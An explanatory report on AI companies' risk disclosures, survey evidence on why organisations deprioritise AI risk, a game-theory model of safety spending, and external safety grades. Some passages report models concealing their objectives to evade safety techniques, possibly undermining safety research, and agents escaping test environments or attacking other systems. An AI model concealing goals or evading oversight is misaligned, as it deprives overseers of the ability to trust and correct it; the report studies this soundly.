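Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is the main exception. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is a poor measure of danger, though. Quantinuum came second with 50,400 words, and its quantum computers are not expected to cause a global catastrophe. Lawyers have an extra reason to be thorough in these documents, because a law that protects companies' forecasts from some lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings.

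Anthropic's risk disclosure is more unusual for its content than for its length. The company tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It warns that autonomous models could do harm at scale without human involvement. It also lists misuse by people, from phishing to biological threats.

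Two of the warnings concern Anthropic's risk management itself. The company's models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. These warnings are more useful than the remark about existential risk for judging whether the company's test results will be reliable in two years.

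Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic accident. Premiums normally give investors an outside check on a company's risk, because a company that pays ten times its competitor's premium probably has a problem. If no insurer will sell coverage, investors have to rely on the company's own assessment, and victims may have to rely on the government.

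Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Listing both accidents and extra testing as risks is consistent from an investor's point of view, since an accident and a slow launch both cost money. Given this warning, the prospectus can't be read as a promise to spend more on testing.

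Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the danger. He observes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. Yet the company tells investors that it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Together, these passages imply that the company depends commercially on a process that could also make its models harder to control.

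Investors may focus on risks other than catastrophe, such as computing supply. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, and what would happen if it arrived late. A chip shortage would reduce next year's revenue, so it meets the materiality test much more clearly than a catastrophe that may never happen.

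### What other AI companies tell investors

Alphabet and Microsoft have warned investors about AI since well before ChatGPT. In their 2018 annual reports, Microsoft mentioned flawed algorithms and biased data, and Alphabet warned that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that hurt its brands.

Microsoft's report for the year to June 2025 is more detailed. According to the Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), Microsoft warns that its reputation could suffer if people use its AI systems in "unintended or inappropriate" ways, fraudsters exploit them, or attackers find weaknesses in them.

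Meta has been vaguer. In a passage that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote, it warned that there was "no assurance" that AI would improve its products or benefit its business, which any company could write about any technology. It also said that it may not control how third parties use its AI. The researchers saw this pattern across the ten largest American technology companies, which tended to attribute wider harms to other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged that their own design decisions might contribute.

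Google, Meta and Microsoft promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks from their models. The researchers found nothing about dangerous capabilities in the Maastricht sample, which included the three companies' annual reports for that year. The companies may have seen no contradiction, because a danger serious enough for a safety framework can still be small compared with the profits from advertising or office software.

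xAI's position has moved in the same direction. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so xAI's models are now one business within a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. A given loss from a chatbot accident is less likely to be material to SpaceX than it was to xAI by itself.

Z.ai and MiniMax sold their shares in Hong Kong, where companies must also describe their risks but American case law on materiality does not apply. Both had more immediate problems to explain than an AI catastrophe. The United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, restricting its access to American technology. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement that September. Investors can act on a lawsuit or a blacklisting more easily because it has a date and a likely cost.

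### Priority or legal caution?

Critics see most risk factors as a defence against lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in February 2026 that companies feel compelled to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) says that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, it expected them to take up two or three pages.

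If an extra paragraph costs $20,000 in lawyers' time and leaving it out could lead to a $200 million settlement, the paragraph is worth writing as long as it reduces the chance of that settlement by more than 0.01 percentage points. A company's practical threshold for including a risk is therefore far lower than the Supreme Court's test, and companies now disclose the mass of trivial detail that the Court feared. Once most competitors mention AI, leaving it out starts to look negligent, which could explain much of the jump from 12% to 83%.

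Defenders reply that a warning in a filing is more serious than one in a blog post. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* interprets the new disclosures as a shift from treating AI as routine technology to treating it as a board-level risk. Anthropic's critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. But The State of AI, a trade site, argues that a risk factor differs from branding because the company is legally liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy its shares. The sentences about insurance and hidden objectives also seem unlikely to attract customers.

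Specific risk warnings protect companies better in lawsuits. A federal law shields forecasts in annual reports from some fraud claims if the company includes meaningful warnings, and courts give little weight to boilerplate. Pomerantz, a law firm that sues companies on behalf of investors, adds that warnings left unchanged from year to year may suggest that the risk has already happened. In 2018, Alphabet discovered a fault in Google+, its former social network, that had exposed users' private data, but it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court let the shareholders' case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company takes a similar legal risk if it warns that its agents "could" escape their test environment when they already have.

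European evidence partly supports the defenders. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) finds a similar rise after 2023 among the S&P Europe 350, many of which are less exposed to lawsuits from American shareholders, though imitation could explain part of the rise there too. In America, fear of lawsuits has also outpaced actual lawsuits. The Brattle consultants found only 23 AI-related cases that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000, and just three involved public companies. Most concerned people who had exaggerated what their AI could do or used it to promote a fraud, rather than companies that had concealed its dangers.

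Spending and expertise would be better evidence of priority than risk disclosures, but the little evidence available is discouraging. According to the Conference Board, the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risk rose to 83%, while disclosed AI expertise among their directors rose from 1.5% in 2021 to only 2.7% in 2025. In its survey of executives, 9% thought their company was very prepared to comply with AI regulation. A company can add a risk factor much faster than it can find a qualified director or build a testing team, which takes months.

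The presence of an AI risk factor is therefore almost no evidence that a company prioritizes the risk, because careful and careless companies have the same reason to include one. The wording is somewhat more informative. If a company names an incident, admits a weakness in its own testing or describes what it is doing about a danger, its lawyers have at least talked to its technical staff. Cognizant, an information technology company, came closer to this kind of detail than most companies in the Maastricht sample when it told investors that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias requires significant investment and could reduce its profit margins.

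The counts may soon become harder to interpret. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (July 2026), Atkins discussed letting companies omit immaterial information that other disclosure rules require. He has also raised the idea of a safe harbour for shorter risk factors. The CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) expected a proposal in the autumn on disclosure by the largest companies. If lawyers feel safer omitting information, the share of companies that disclose AI risks could fall without anyone taking those risks less seriously.

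### Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks also distinguish the risks that matter, but they do so by assessing the model rather than the effect on shareholders. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, covers severe harm no matter who bears it. In its report on catastrophic risk, Anthropic judges its systems by their capabilities and its measures to contain them, regardless of how much the company earns.

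In a hypothetical case, a company earning $100 billion a year develops a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The company's lawyers might estimate the expected loss at well under 1% of earnings and leave last year's risk factors unchanged. But its testers would report that the model had crossed a threshold, and the company's safety framework would require stronger safeguards before release. By contrast, the lawyers would write several paragraphs about a large copyright lawsuit, which the safety framework would not cover.

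A company must publish a description of a material risk, but it can then carry on as before. Reaching a capability threshold is supposed to change what the company does, as it did when Astra's hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict work on the model. Thresholds also avoid some of the guesswork in *Basic*, because testers can try to determine whether a model can break into a well-protected network without first estimating how likely anyone is to use it for that.

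A model that crosses a risk threshold may reach customers months late, and the lost revenue could be material even if the danger itself is not. Investors would then learn about the delay because it costs them money.

Thresholds also have weaknesses, mainly that the company chooses them and can change them. The penalties for breaking a safety framework are also much smaller than those for misleading investors. California's maximum fine is $1 million, a tiny fraction of what Alphabet paid to settle a claim that it had misled shareholders about a data leak. A company's lawyers therefore have a much stronger financial reason to check what it tells investors about safety than what it promises everyone else.

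## Why do organisations say AI risk is not a priority?

When pollsters ask companies that use AI what holds back their risk work, they mostly answer that they lack the knowledge, cannot measure the benefit or have no budget for it. They rarely say that the risks are unimportant. Frontier developers instead say that competitors would overtake a company that slowed down, that the science is too unsettled, that governments should set the rules, that safety is everyone's job, or that the largest risks are exaggerated. Some of these reasons explain quite well why a company neglects risk work, but few show that the risk is small.

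### What adopters answer

PwC (2024) asked about this most directly. In April 2024, it surveyed 1,001 American executives whose companies used AI or intended to, and asked them to rank the "biggest challenges" their companies faced or had faced when investing in responsible AI. According to Tech Brew's *Companies are lagging on responsible AI safeguards, PwC report finds*, 29% ranked the difficulty of quantifying risk reduction first. Another 15% said responsible AI was not a budgetary priority, and 15% said their leaders were unclear about its value.

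The closest recent equivalent is McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares their answers with those from the previous survey. Neither survey included China.

| Main obstacles to responsible AI | Previous survey | Latest survey |
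|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Answers in the latest survey add up to 226% because respondents could name several obstacles. PwC counted only the challenge each executive ranked first, so comparing the two surveys does not show that budget problems have tripled since 2024. Both surveys also ask what gets in the way of responsible AI, which assumes the company wants to do it. An executive who considers responsible AI a waste of time has few suitable answers to choose from.

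PwC and McKinsey sell advice on managing AI risk, so they benefit if readers conclude that companies need help. This interest probably affects which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers more than it affects the percentages.

JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports that nearly 80% of executives in a 2026 survey called responsible AI a top corporate priority. This is probably the survey that Quinn describes in *How Are Tech Execs Investing in AI in 2026?*, which covered senior AI and data executives at 110 of the largest American companies. In that survey, 99% of companies also said that investment in data and AI was a priority, so we can't learn much from executives calling responsible AI one.

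However, few business leaders put risk first when they have to choose. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior American business leaders who responded in February and March 2026. *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that only 11% said companies should focus most on risk and compliance to make AI succeed. Yet 46% of the same group named governance and compliance failures as a leading cause of disappointing results from AI. Grant Thornton also sells governance advice, but that gives it no reason to want the 11% figure to be so low.

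### Is the benefit too hard to measure?

AI risk is hard to measure because, as PwC points out, little data exists on how often AI incidents happen or what they cost. In McKinsey's survey, 8% of organisations (about 40 companies) reported an incident, which is far too few to estimate the cost of a particular kind of failure in a particular industry.

This reason would justify a low ranking only if companies demanded the same proof from everything else they fund, and they clearly don't demand it from AI itself. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. But in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June, 60% expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

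Executives may have good reason to expect more from AI than from testing it. In the same survey, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Still, many companies accept a forecast as a reason to buy AI but not as a reason to check it.

A company can also make a sensible decision without a precise estimate. Suppose a lender could spend $400,000 a year on testing its loan model for discrimination, and a serious failure would cost it $20 million. The tests pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of failure by more than two percentage points. The lender may not know whether the reduction would be four points or eight, but it only needs to be confident that it would be more than two.

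Nobody has agreed how much risk work is enough. In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 13 experts whether companies were investing adequately in responsible AI. *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* reports that 11 were reluctant to agree, though some of these took no side. David Hardoon of Union Bank of the Philippines asked how anyone could call the investment adequate when companies face different standards and have not settled what is sufficient.

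Others on the panel blamed the pursuit of profit, or companies that underestimate the risks. BCG sells advice on responsible AI, and several panellists ran such programmes, so they were likely to favour more spending. But MIT Sloan Management Review also points out, without relying on their opinions, that a company that invests very little may find no problems because it isn't looking for any. Such a company would then have no evidence to justify a larger budget.

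### Budgets, leaders and missing knowledge

Organisations that answer "not a budgetary priority" are ranking AI risk low without giving a reason. The reason would have to be that the money does more good elsewhere, which may be true at a small company with one harmless chatbot. It is less plausible at the largest companies, where responsible AI takes up a tiny part of the budget. Stanford HAI reports that 22% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue had budgeted $50 million or more for it. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is less than 0.2% of revenue.

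The budget answers also cast doubt on executives' apparent support. In McKinsey's survey, 48% named limited resources as an obstacle, but only 14% named a lack of executive support, even though executives set the budgets. Many of these companies probably have leaders who approve of responsible AI but do not fund it adequately. Some respondents were executives or worked closely with them, and may have found it easier to blame the budget than to criticise executives.

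In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 1,240 people at larger companies how far their organisation was "prepared to invest (reduce revenue, increase costs)" to comply with its responsible AI initiatives. Fewer than half believed that their company was prepared to invest adequately. The question's wording is better than asking about priorities, because it reminds people that the company would have to give something up.

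Lack of knowledge is the most common reason given in the latest survey. It excuses doing risk work badly at first, but it would justify giving that work a low priority only if a company could neither acquire the knowledge nor wait before using the AI. Most companies can do at least one of these. When Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024, only about a fifth said they had too few people skilled in technical risk reduction, AI security, law or governance, and 32% said the same of human-centred design (making systems that suit the people who use them).

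The difference between a fifth and McKinsey's 59% may come from the wording, since "knowledge and training" can cover ordinary employees as well as specialists. If so, the knowledge gap is partly a budget decision, because a company can buy AI tools for all its employees and train only a few of them. In Grant Thornton's survey, 34% of finance leaders called training underfunded, more than any other AI investment.

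### Has the company judged the risk or ignored it?

Survey answers may not show whether a company that calls an AI risk unimportant has studied the risk and found it small, or has never studied it.

An organisation may rank AI risk low because it has assessed the risk or because it has never thought about it. For example, a furniture retailer might use a chatbot to suggest sofas. Its managers list what the chatbot can do, confirm that it cannot see customers' payment details, and have someone try to make it produce offensive answers. They conclude that the risk is low, record who decided this, and agree to review the decision if the chatbot is ever allowed to issue refunds. This retailer is right to rank AI risk low. A competitor with the same chatbot may give the risk the same ranking without any assessment. The missing assessment makes no difference until someone connects the competitor's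 chatbot to the refund system.

Four sources help to show how many companies have looked at AI risk: two PwC surveys, the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025).

| Survey | Does the organisation sell risk services? | Result |
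|---|---|---|
| DSIT, January to February 2024, 350 UK businesses | No | Among those without security practices specific to AI, 14% had not considered them or knew too little, and 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive |
| PwC, April 2024, 1,001 US executives | Yes | 58% had completed a preliminary assessment of AI risks |
| EY, March to April 2025, 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Yes | 76% used AI agents or planned to within a year, and 56% were familiar with the risks |
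| PwC, published April 2026, chief executives worldwide | Yes | 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk |

Only the British survey separates the two explanations, and it finds them equally common. Few companies gave each answer, perhaps 20, and the sample does not represent British business as a whole. The question was also only about security. But the respondents were responsible for their company's security, so they had probably considered it more often than their colleagues had.

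In PwC's 2024 survey, 42% of executives did not report completing even a preliminary assessment. They could not have known that their company's AI risks were small, although some may have been right to think so. In EY's figures, 76% of companies were using or planning to use agents and 56% were familiar with the risks, so at least a fifth were using or planning to use agents without being familiar with the risks. PwC's 2026 figure is weaker evidence, because a company can examine a risk carefully without a formal process.

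The true share of companies that have assessed their risks may be lower than these surveys suggest. Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, who leads PwC's work on responsible AI, told Tech Brew that the survey results did not always match what the firm saw at its clients. Companies with ordinary privacy or cybersecurity practices sometimes assumed these amounted to a responsible AI programme.

Reuel and colleagues asked executives which risks were relevant to their AI systems, now or in future. About half chose privacy and data governance (51%), cybersecurity (47%) and reliability (45%). Far fewer chose fairness (29%), accountability (26%), which included copyright violations, or risks to the business (12%), such as a poor return on AI. Companies that did not choose a risk may have ruled it out or never considered it. Fairness matters little if a company uses AI only to predict when its machines will break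 down, but that is probably not true of all the 71% that did not choose it.

The survey, which Stanford researchers carried out with the consulting firm Accenture, also left out the companies most likely to dismiss AI risk, because the interview ended if an executive saw no relevant risks and expected no regulation of AI within five years. It therefore understates how many companies see no relevant risks. Reuel and colleagues also asked only about measures against the risks an executive had selected, so a company that recognised one risk and dealt with it could score higher than a company that recognised six and dealt with four.

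Some companies identify a risk but do not act to reduce it. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% were actively reducing it. The gap was 11 percentage points for intellectual property and 3 for inaccurate answers. Companies seem to act sooner on faults they see every day, since an employee who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can complain immediately.

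### Leaving the risk to the supplier

Adopters also rank AI risk low because they think managing it is someone else's job. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, 88% said that the developers of the underlying models were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. This is reasonable for dangers that only the developer can test for or fix, but much less so when a bank lets a chatbot advise on mortgages, because the developer doesn't know that the bank is doing this.

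Relying on a supplier would justify giving AI risk a low priority if adopters told suppliers what they needed and checked that they got it. But many adopters seem to depend on protection they have not asked for. When DSIT asked British businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features or requirements into their models, 39% said no and another 33% were unsure.

Some developers would rather leave responsibility to the companies that build products with their models. During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, argued that lawmakers should regulate products built with AI instead of the models. If developers and product makers each expect the other to deal with a risk, both can give it a low priority and leave it unaddressed.

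### Would a careful company lose to its competitors?

Frontier developers most often cite competition as their reason, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it to justify weakening their promises to pause. The argument is strong because it can lead even managers who take the risk seriously to cut safety work.

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion a year. Each can spend $2 billion a year on full safety work or skip it.

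- If both make the same choice, each sells $10 billion worth of services.
- If only one skips the safety work, it launches sooner and takes $4 billion in sales from the other.
- Each company that skips the work might cause an accident. On average this costs the company itself $2 billion a year, and it costs the other company $2 billion as well, because customers lose trust in both.

The table shows each company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, ignoring all other costs.

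| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A skips it** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If company B manages risk carefully, company A would earn $8 billion by doing the same and $12 billion by skipping the work. If B skips it, A would earn $2 billion by being careful and $6 billion by skipping it too. Either way, A makes $4 billion more by skipping the work. B faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn $6 billion each, although both would prefer the $8 billion they would each earn if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

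A saves $2 billion by skipping safety work, wins $4 billion in sales, and loses $2 billion to its own accidents, for a net gain of $4 billion. Anything that takes more than another $4 billion from a company that skips the work makes skipping it unprofitable.

| Change | Effect on a company that skips the work | Its profit if the other is careful | Its profit if both are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
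| Liability | Pays an average of $5 billion more a year for harm to the public | 7 | 8 |
| Customer demand | Loses $1 billion in sales to the careful company instead of gaining $4 billion | 7 | 8 |
| Shared rules | Has a 50% chance of a $10 billion fine | 7 | 8 |

In all three cases a company also does better by being careful when the other one is not, so both do the safety work.

Liability gives a company enough reason to reduce risk only if it can pay for the harm it causes. For example, a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm amounts to an average of $5 billion a year. But the owners of a company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so that chance costs them at most $1 billion a year on average. Skipping risk management that costs more than that is still profitable for them.

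Customers can reward careful companies only if they can tell which ones are careful. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on the same tests of ability, but most don't publish results on the common tests of safety and responsible AI. Buyers can therefore easily compare two models' programming skills but not how well they resist misuse, and many buyers don't ask about safety.

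Shared rules need a penalty large enough to change what companies do. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.025% of the $4 billion that a company gains in the example. A regulator that could stop a launch would have much more influence, because a company gains nothing by skipping safety work to launch first if it cannot launch.

Competition justifies a low ranking only if a careful company would lose a lot of business and has no way of changing the rules. The amount of business lost seems to depend on the length of the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for weeks in 2026 without appearing to lose much ground. If A loses no sales from a short delay, it saves $2 billion by skipping the work but loses $2 billion to accidents, so it has no financial reason to prefer either choice. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose far more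 business. Competition is therefore a convincing argument against a long pause by one company, but a weak argument against another two weeks of testing.

The example also leaves out the harm to people outside the two companies. Including it strengthens the case for safety work but does not change what either company earns.

Businesses that adopt AI feel competitive pressure too, and some of it rests on a mistake. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 British businesses between February and May 2025, then interviewed 100 of them at greater length. Many AI users in the longer interviews said they had adopted it to stay competitive. They thought most businesses were using AI and that they would fall behind if they didn't, but only 16% of businesses in the survey were using it. Most of those interviewed also said that their concerns about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed them.

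### Is the science too unsettled for a plan?

When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for its 2026 AI Safety Index, Z.ai replied that the science was too unsettled for it to publish a plan. Z.ai is largely right that the science is unsettled. Researchers disagree about how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a method that works this year may fail on next year's models.

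The conclusion follows only if a provisional plan is worse than none. It could be worse if a company felt bound to follow an outdated test and ignored a new danger, but companies can revise their plans, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks despite facing the same scientific uncertainty. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had itself promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one.

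Much of a risk management plan, such as naming the person who has the authority to delay a release, does not depend on the science. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to rank a risk low. If engineers cannot work out how much weight a bridge will hold, they have a reason to keep lorries off it.

### Should governments set the rules?

Companies that give this reason are often right that the solution is a shared rule. In the example of A and B, such a rule lets both earn more than they would by skipping safety work. A company that believes this should support rules when lawmakers propose them, and in the meantime do whatever safety work it can afford alone.

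AI companies have both supported and opposed regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, saying the federal government should handle the matter. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that launched in 2025 with over $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law.

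A company can oppose a particular bill in good faith, because a bad rule may be worse than none. But a company that waits for rules while opposing most of those proposed can wait indefinitely. Adopters have a better reason to wait, since 41% of them name uncertainty about regulation as an obstacle and few can influence it. They can still check for some risks without a new law, such as whether a retailer's chatbot reveals customers' addresses.

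### Is safety everyone's job?

Elon Musk has used this argument to explain why xAI does not rely on a separate safety department. The argument has some merit. Product teams can ignore a safety department that has no power, while its existence can still make the company look careful. Engineers who feel responsible for a fault may also fix it before anyone else notices.

The argument would justify having few dedicated staff if every team had the time, skill and incentive to look for dangers, and if someone noticed the dangers that no single team covered. The evidence is limited but weighs against the argument. McKinsey scored organisations from one to four on the maturity of their responsible AI. Organisations that gave the job to a dedicated AI governance team, or to internal audit and ethics staff, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where no department was clearly responsible. Part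 of this difference is automatic, because governance counts towards the score. A company that cares about the subject is also more likely both to appoint someone and to score well.

xAI's own record includes a clear failure. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic messages shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI. The company removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. A separate team with the power to delay the update might have caught the problem in testing. One incident cannot prove that, and OpenAI, which has many more safety staff, has had serious accidents too. But when everyone is responsible for a release, it is difficult to say who should have stopped this one.

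### Are the largest risks exaggerated?

Several industry leaders have rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Mensch told The New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," and that he was "a strong atheist" and did not believe in A.G.I. (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at almost any mental task). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal that October that the fear of AI soon becoming dangerously powerful was "complete B.S." He thought the language models of the time lacked basic abilities that a cat has, such as understanding the physical world.

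This is the only one of the developers' reasons that directly claims the risk is small. To justify giving risk work in general a low priority, the claim would also have to hold for risks other than extinction. A model that understands the physical world less well than a cat can still break into a hospital's computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems, and OpenAI later classified the hacking abilities of its Astra model as Critical. These events are serious whether or not one believes in artificial general intelligence.

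The sceptics' case about extinction is harder to test because the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with both views. Their confidence in 2024 rested partly on what models could not do then, and models have since become much more capable. Mensch and LeCun also had commercial reasons for their position. Mistral and Meta released models whose weights anyone could download, and a company cannot withdraw such a model if it proves dangerous. People who warn of extinction have interests too, since a product that sounds powerful may attract investors and strict rules may burden smaller competitors.

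Some sceptics argue, more usefully, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that the database relies heavily on English-language news. Wider use of AI would also raise the number even if each system had become safer. If these sceptics are right about where the danger lies, a company should move its risk staff from distant catastrophes to fraud, discrimination and security, but it would have no reason to employ fewer of them.

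## Do better-resourced risk functions prevent harm, and how can outsiders tell?

Nobody has yet shown that AI companies with larger risk functions cause less harm. The best evidence comes from banks, where those whose risk functions had more authority tended to have smaller losses in the 2008 crisis. Outsiders judging an AI company have to rely on grades drawn mostly from its own publications, on a list of incidents that is hard to interpret and, since October 2026, on evaluators who work inside the company.

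### Evidence from the 2008 crisis

Large American banks entered the financial crisis with very different risk functions, so researchers could later compare how they got through it. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a Risk Management Index for 74 large bank holding companies. It combines several facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was a senior executive
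- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and whether it met more often than most

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. They also had lower tail risk, which measures how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

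Banks that appoint powerful risk officers may already be more cautious, and might have avoided bad loans anyway. In an earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, so a culture that never changed could not explain the result. They also controlled for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives, and tried to allow for risk and risk controls influencing each other. A new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the riskiest loans in the same year could still distort the result, but it would be hard to improve much on this design without an experiment.

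However, the index measures authority, not headcount or budgets. A bank could have scored well with 50 risk staff or 5,000. The study is therefore evidence for giving the head of risk a senior post and an attentive board committee, but it provides little evidence about how many people or chips that person needs.

Other research on the same period complicates even the case for authority. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied 157 large banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks expanded their use of new, complex derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that the new officers saw derivatives as a way to raise profits, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for managing risk. Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, found that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives.

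The two findings may be compatible, because a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving them much power. Such a bank could become complacent without controlling its risks any better. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive, which also suggests that the reporting line matters more than the title.

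The findings on banks may not fully carry over to AI. A reckless bank loses its own money, so its shareholders have some reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, and none of these studies measured harm to the public. Banks also have government examiners, who may be part of the reason a strong risk function works.

Another problem is the small number of AI companies. Researchers could compare banks because there were enough of them and they all went through the same crisis. Suppose that a strong risk function halves an AI company's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, from 2% to 1%, and that researchers watch five companies with strong functions and five with weak ones for ten years. On average, they would see 0.5 accidents in the first group and 1 in the second, and there is a 22% chance that they would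 see none in either. Comparing catastrophes will never settle the question in time to be useful, so researchers have to study smaller failures.

### Do adopters with good programmes have fewer failures?

Companies that use AI often have small failures, which should make their risk work easier to study, but most of the evidence so far comes from asking executives. For its Responsible AI Pulse survey in August and September 2025, EY questioned 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 99% said their company had lost money because of AI risks, and 64% put the losses above $1 million. Companies that monitored their AI systems in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

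Self-reports of this kind depend heavily on the question. A few months after EY's survey, only 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. EY had asked about losses from a broad range of risks, including breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, and many of McKinsey's respondents probably wouldn't have called those incidents. A measure that can be 8% or 99% is a weak basis for judging whether any programme works.

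The link between monitoring and revenue could also arise because companies with growing revenue can more easily afford monitoring. Reverse causation can make risk work look useless, too. If a bank sets up a programme because its loan model has just failed, a survey will show both a programme and a large loss at that bank.

EY and BCG both sell help with responsible AI. BCG's claim of 30% fewer failures has the same weaknesses as EY's figures, but it is at least about failures rather than revenue.

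A large adopter could test for itself whether stricter review reduces errors. An insurer with 40 chatbots might introduce a stricter review for 20 of them, chosen at random, and then count wrong answers in a random sample of conversations from all 40. Because the review would be assigned at random, neither profits nor past failures could explain a difference between the groups. Sampling both groups in the same way would prevent better monitoring from looking like worse performance. The insurer could then judge whether the review was worth its cost, but the trial would provide little evidence about the dangers of frontier models.

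### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The most systematic outside comparison of frontier developers is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey answered by five of the companies. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across the six areas.

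| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
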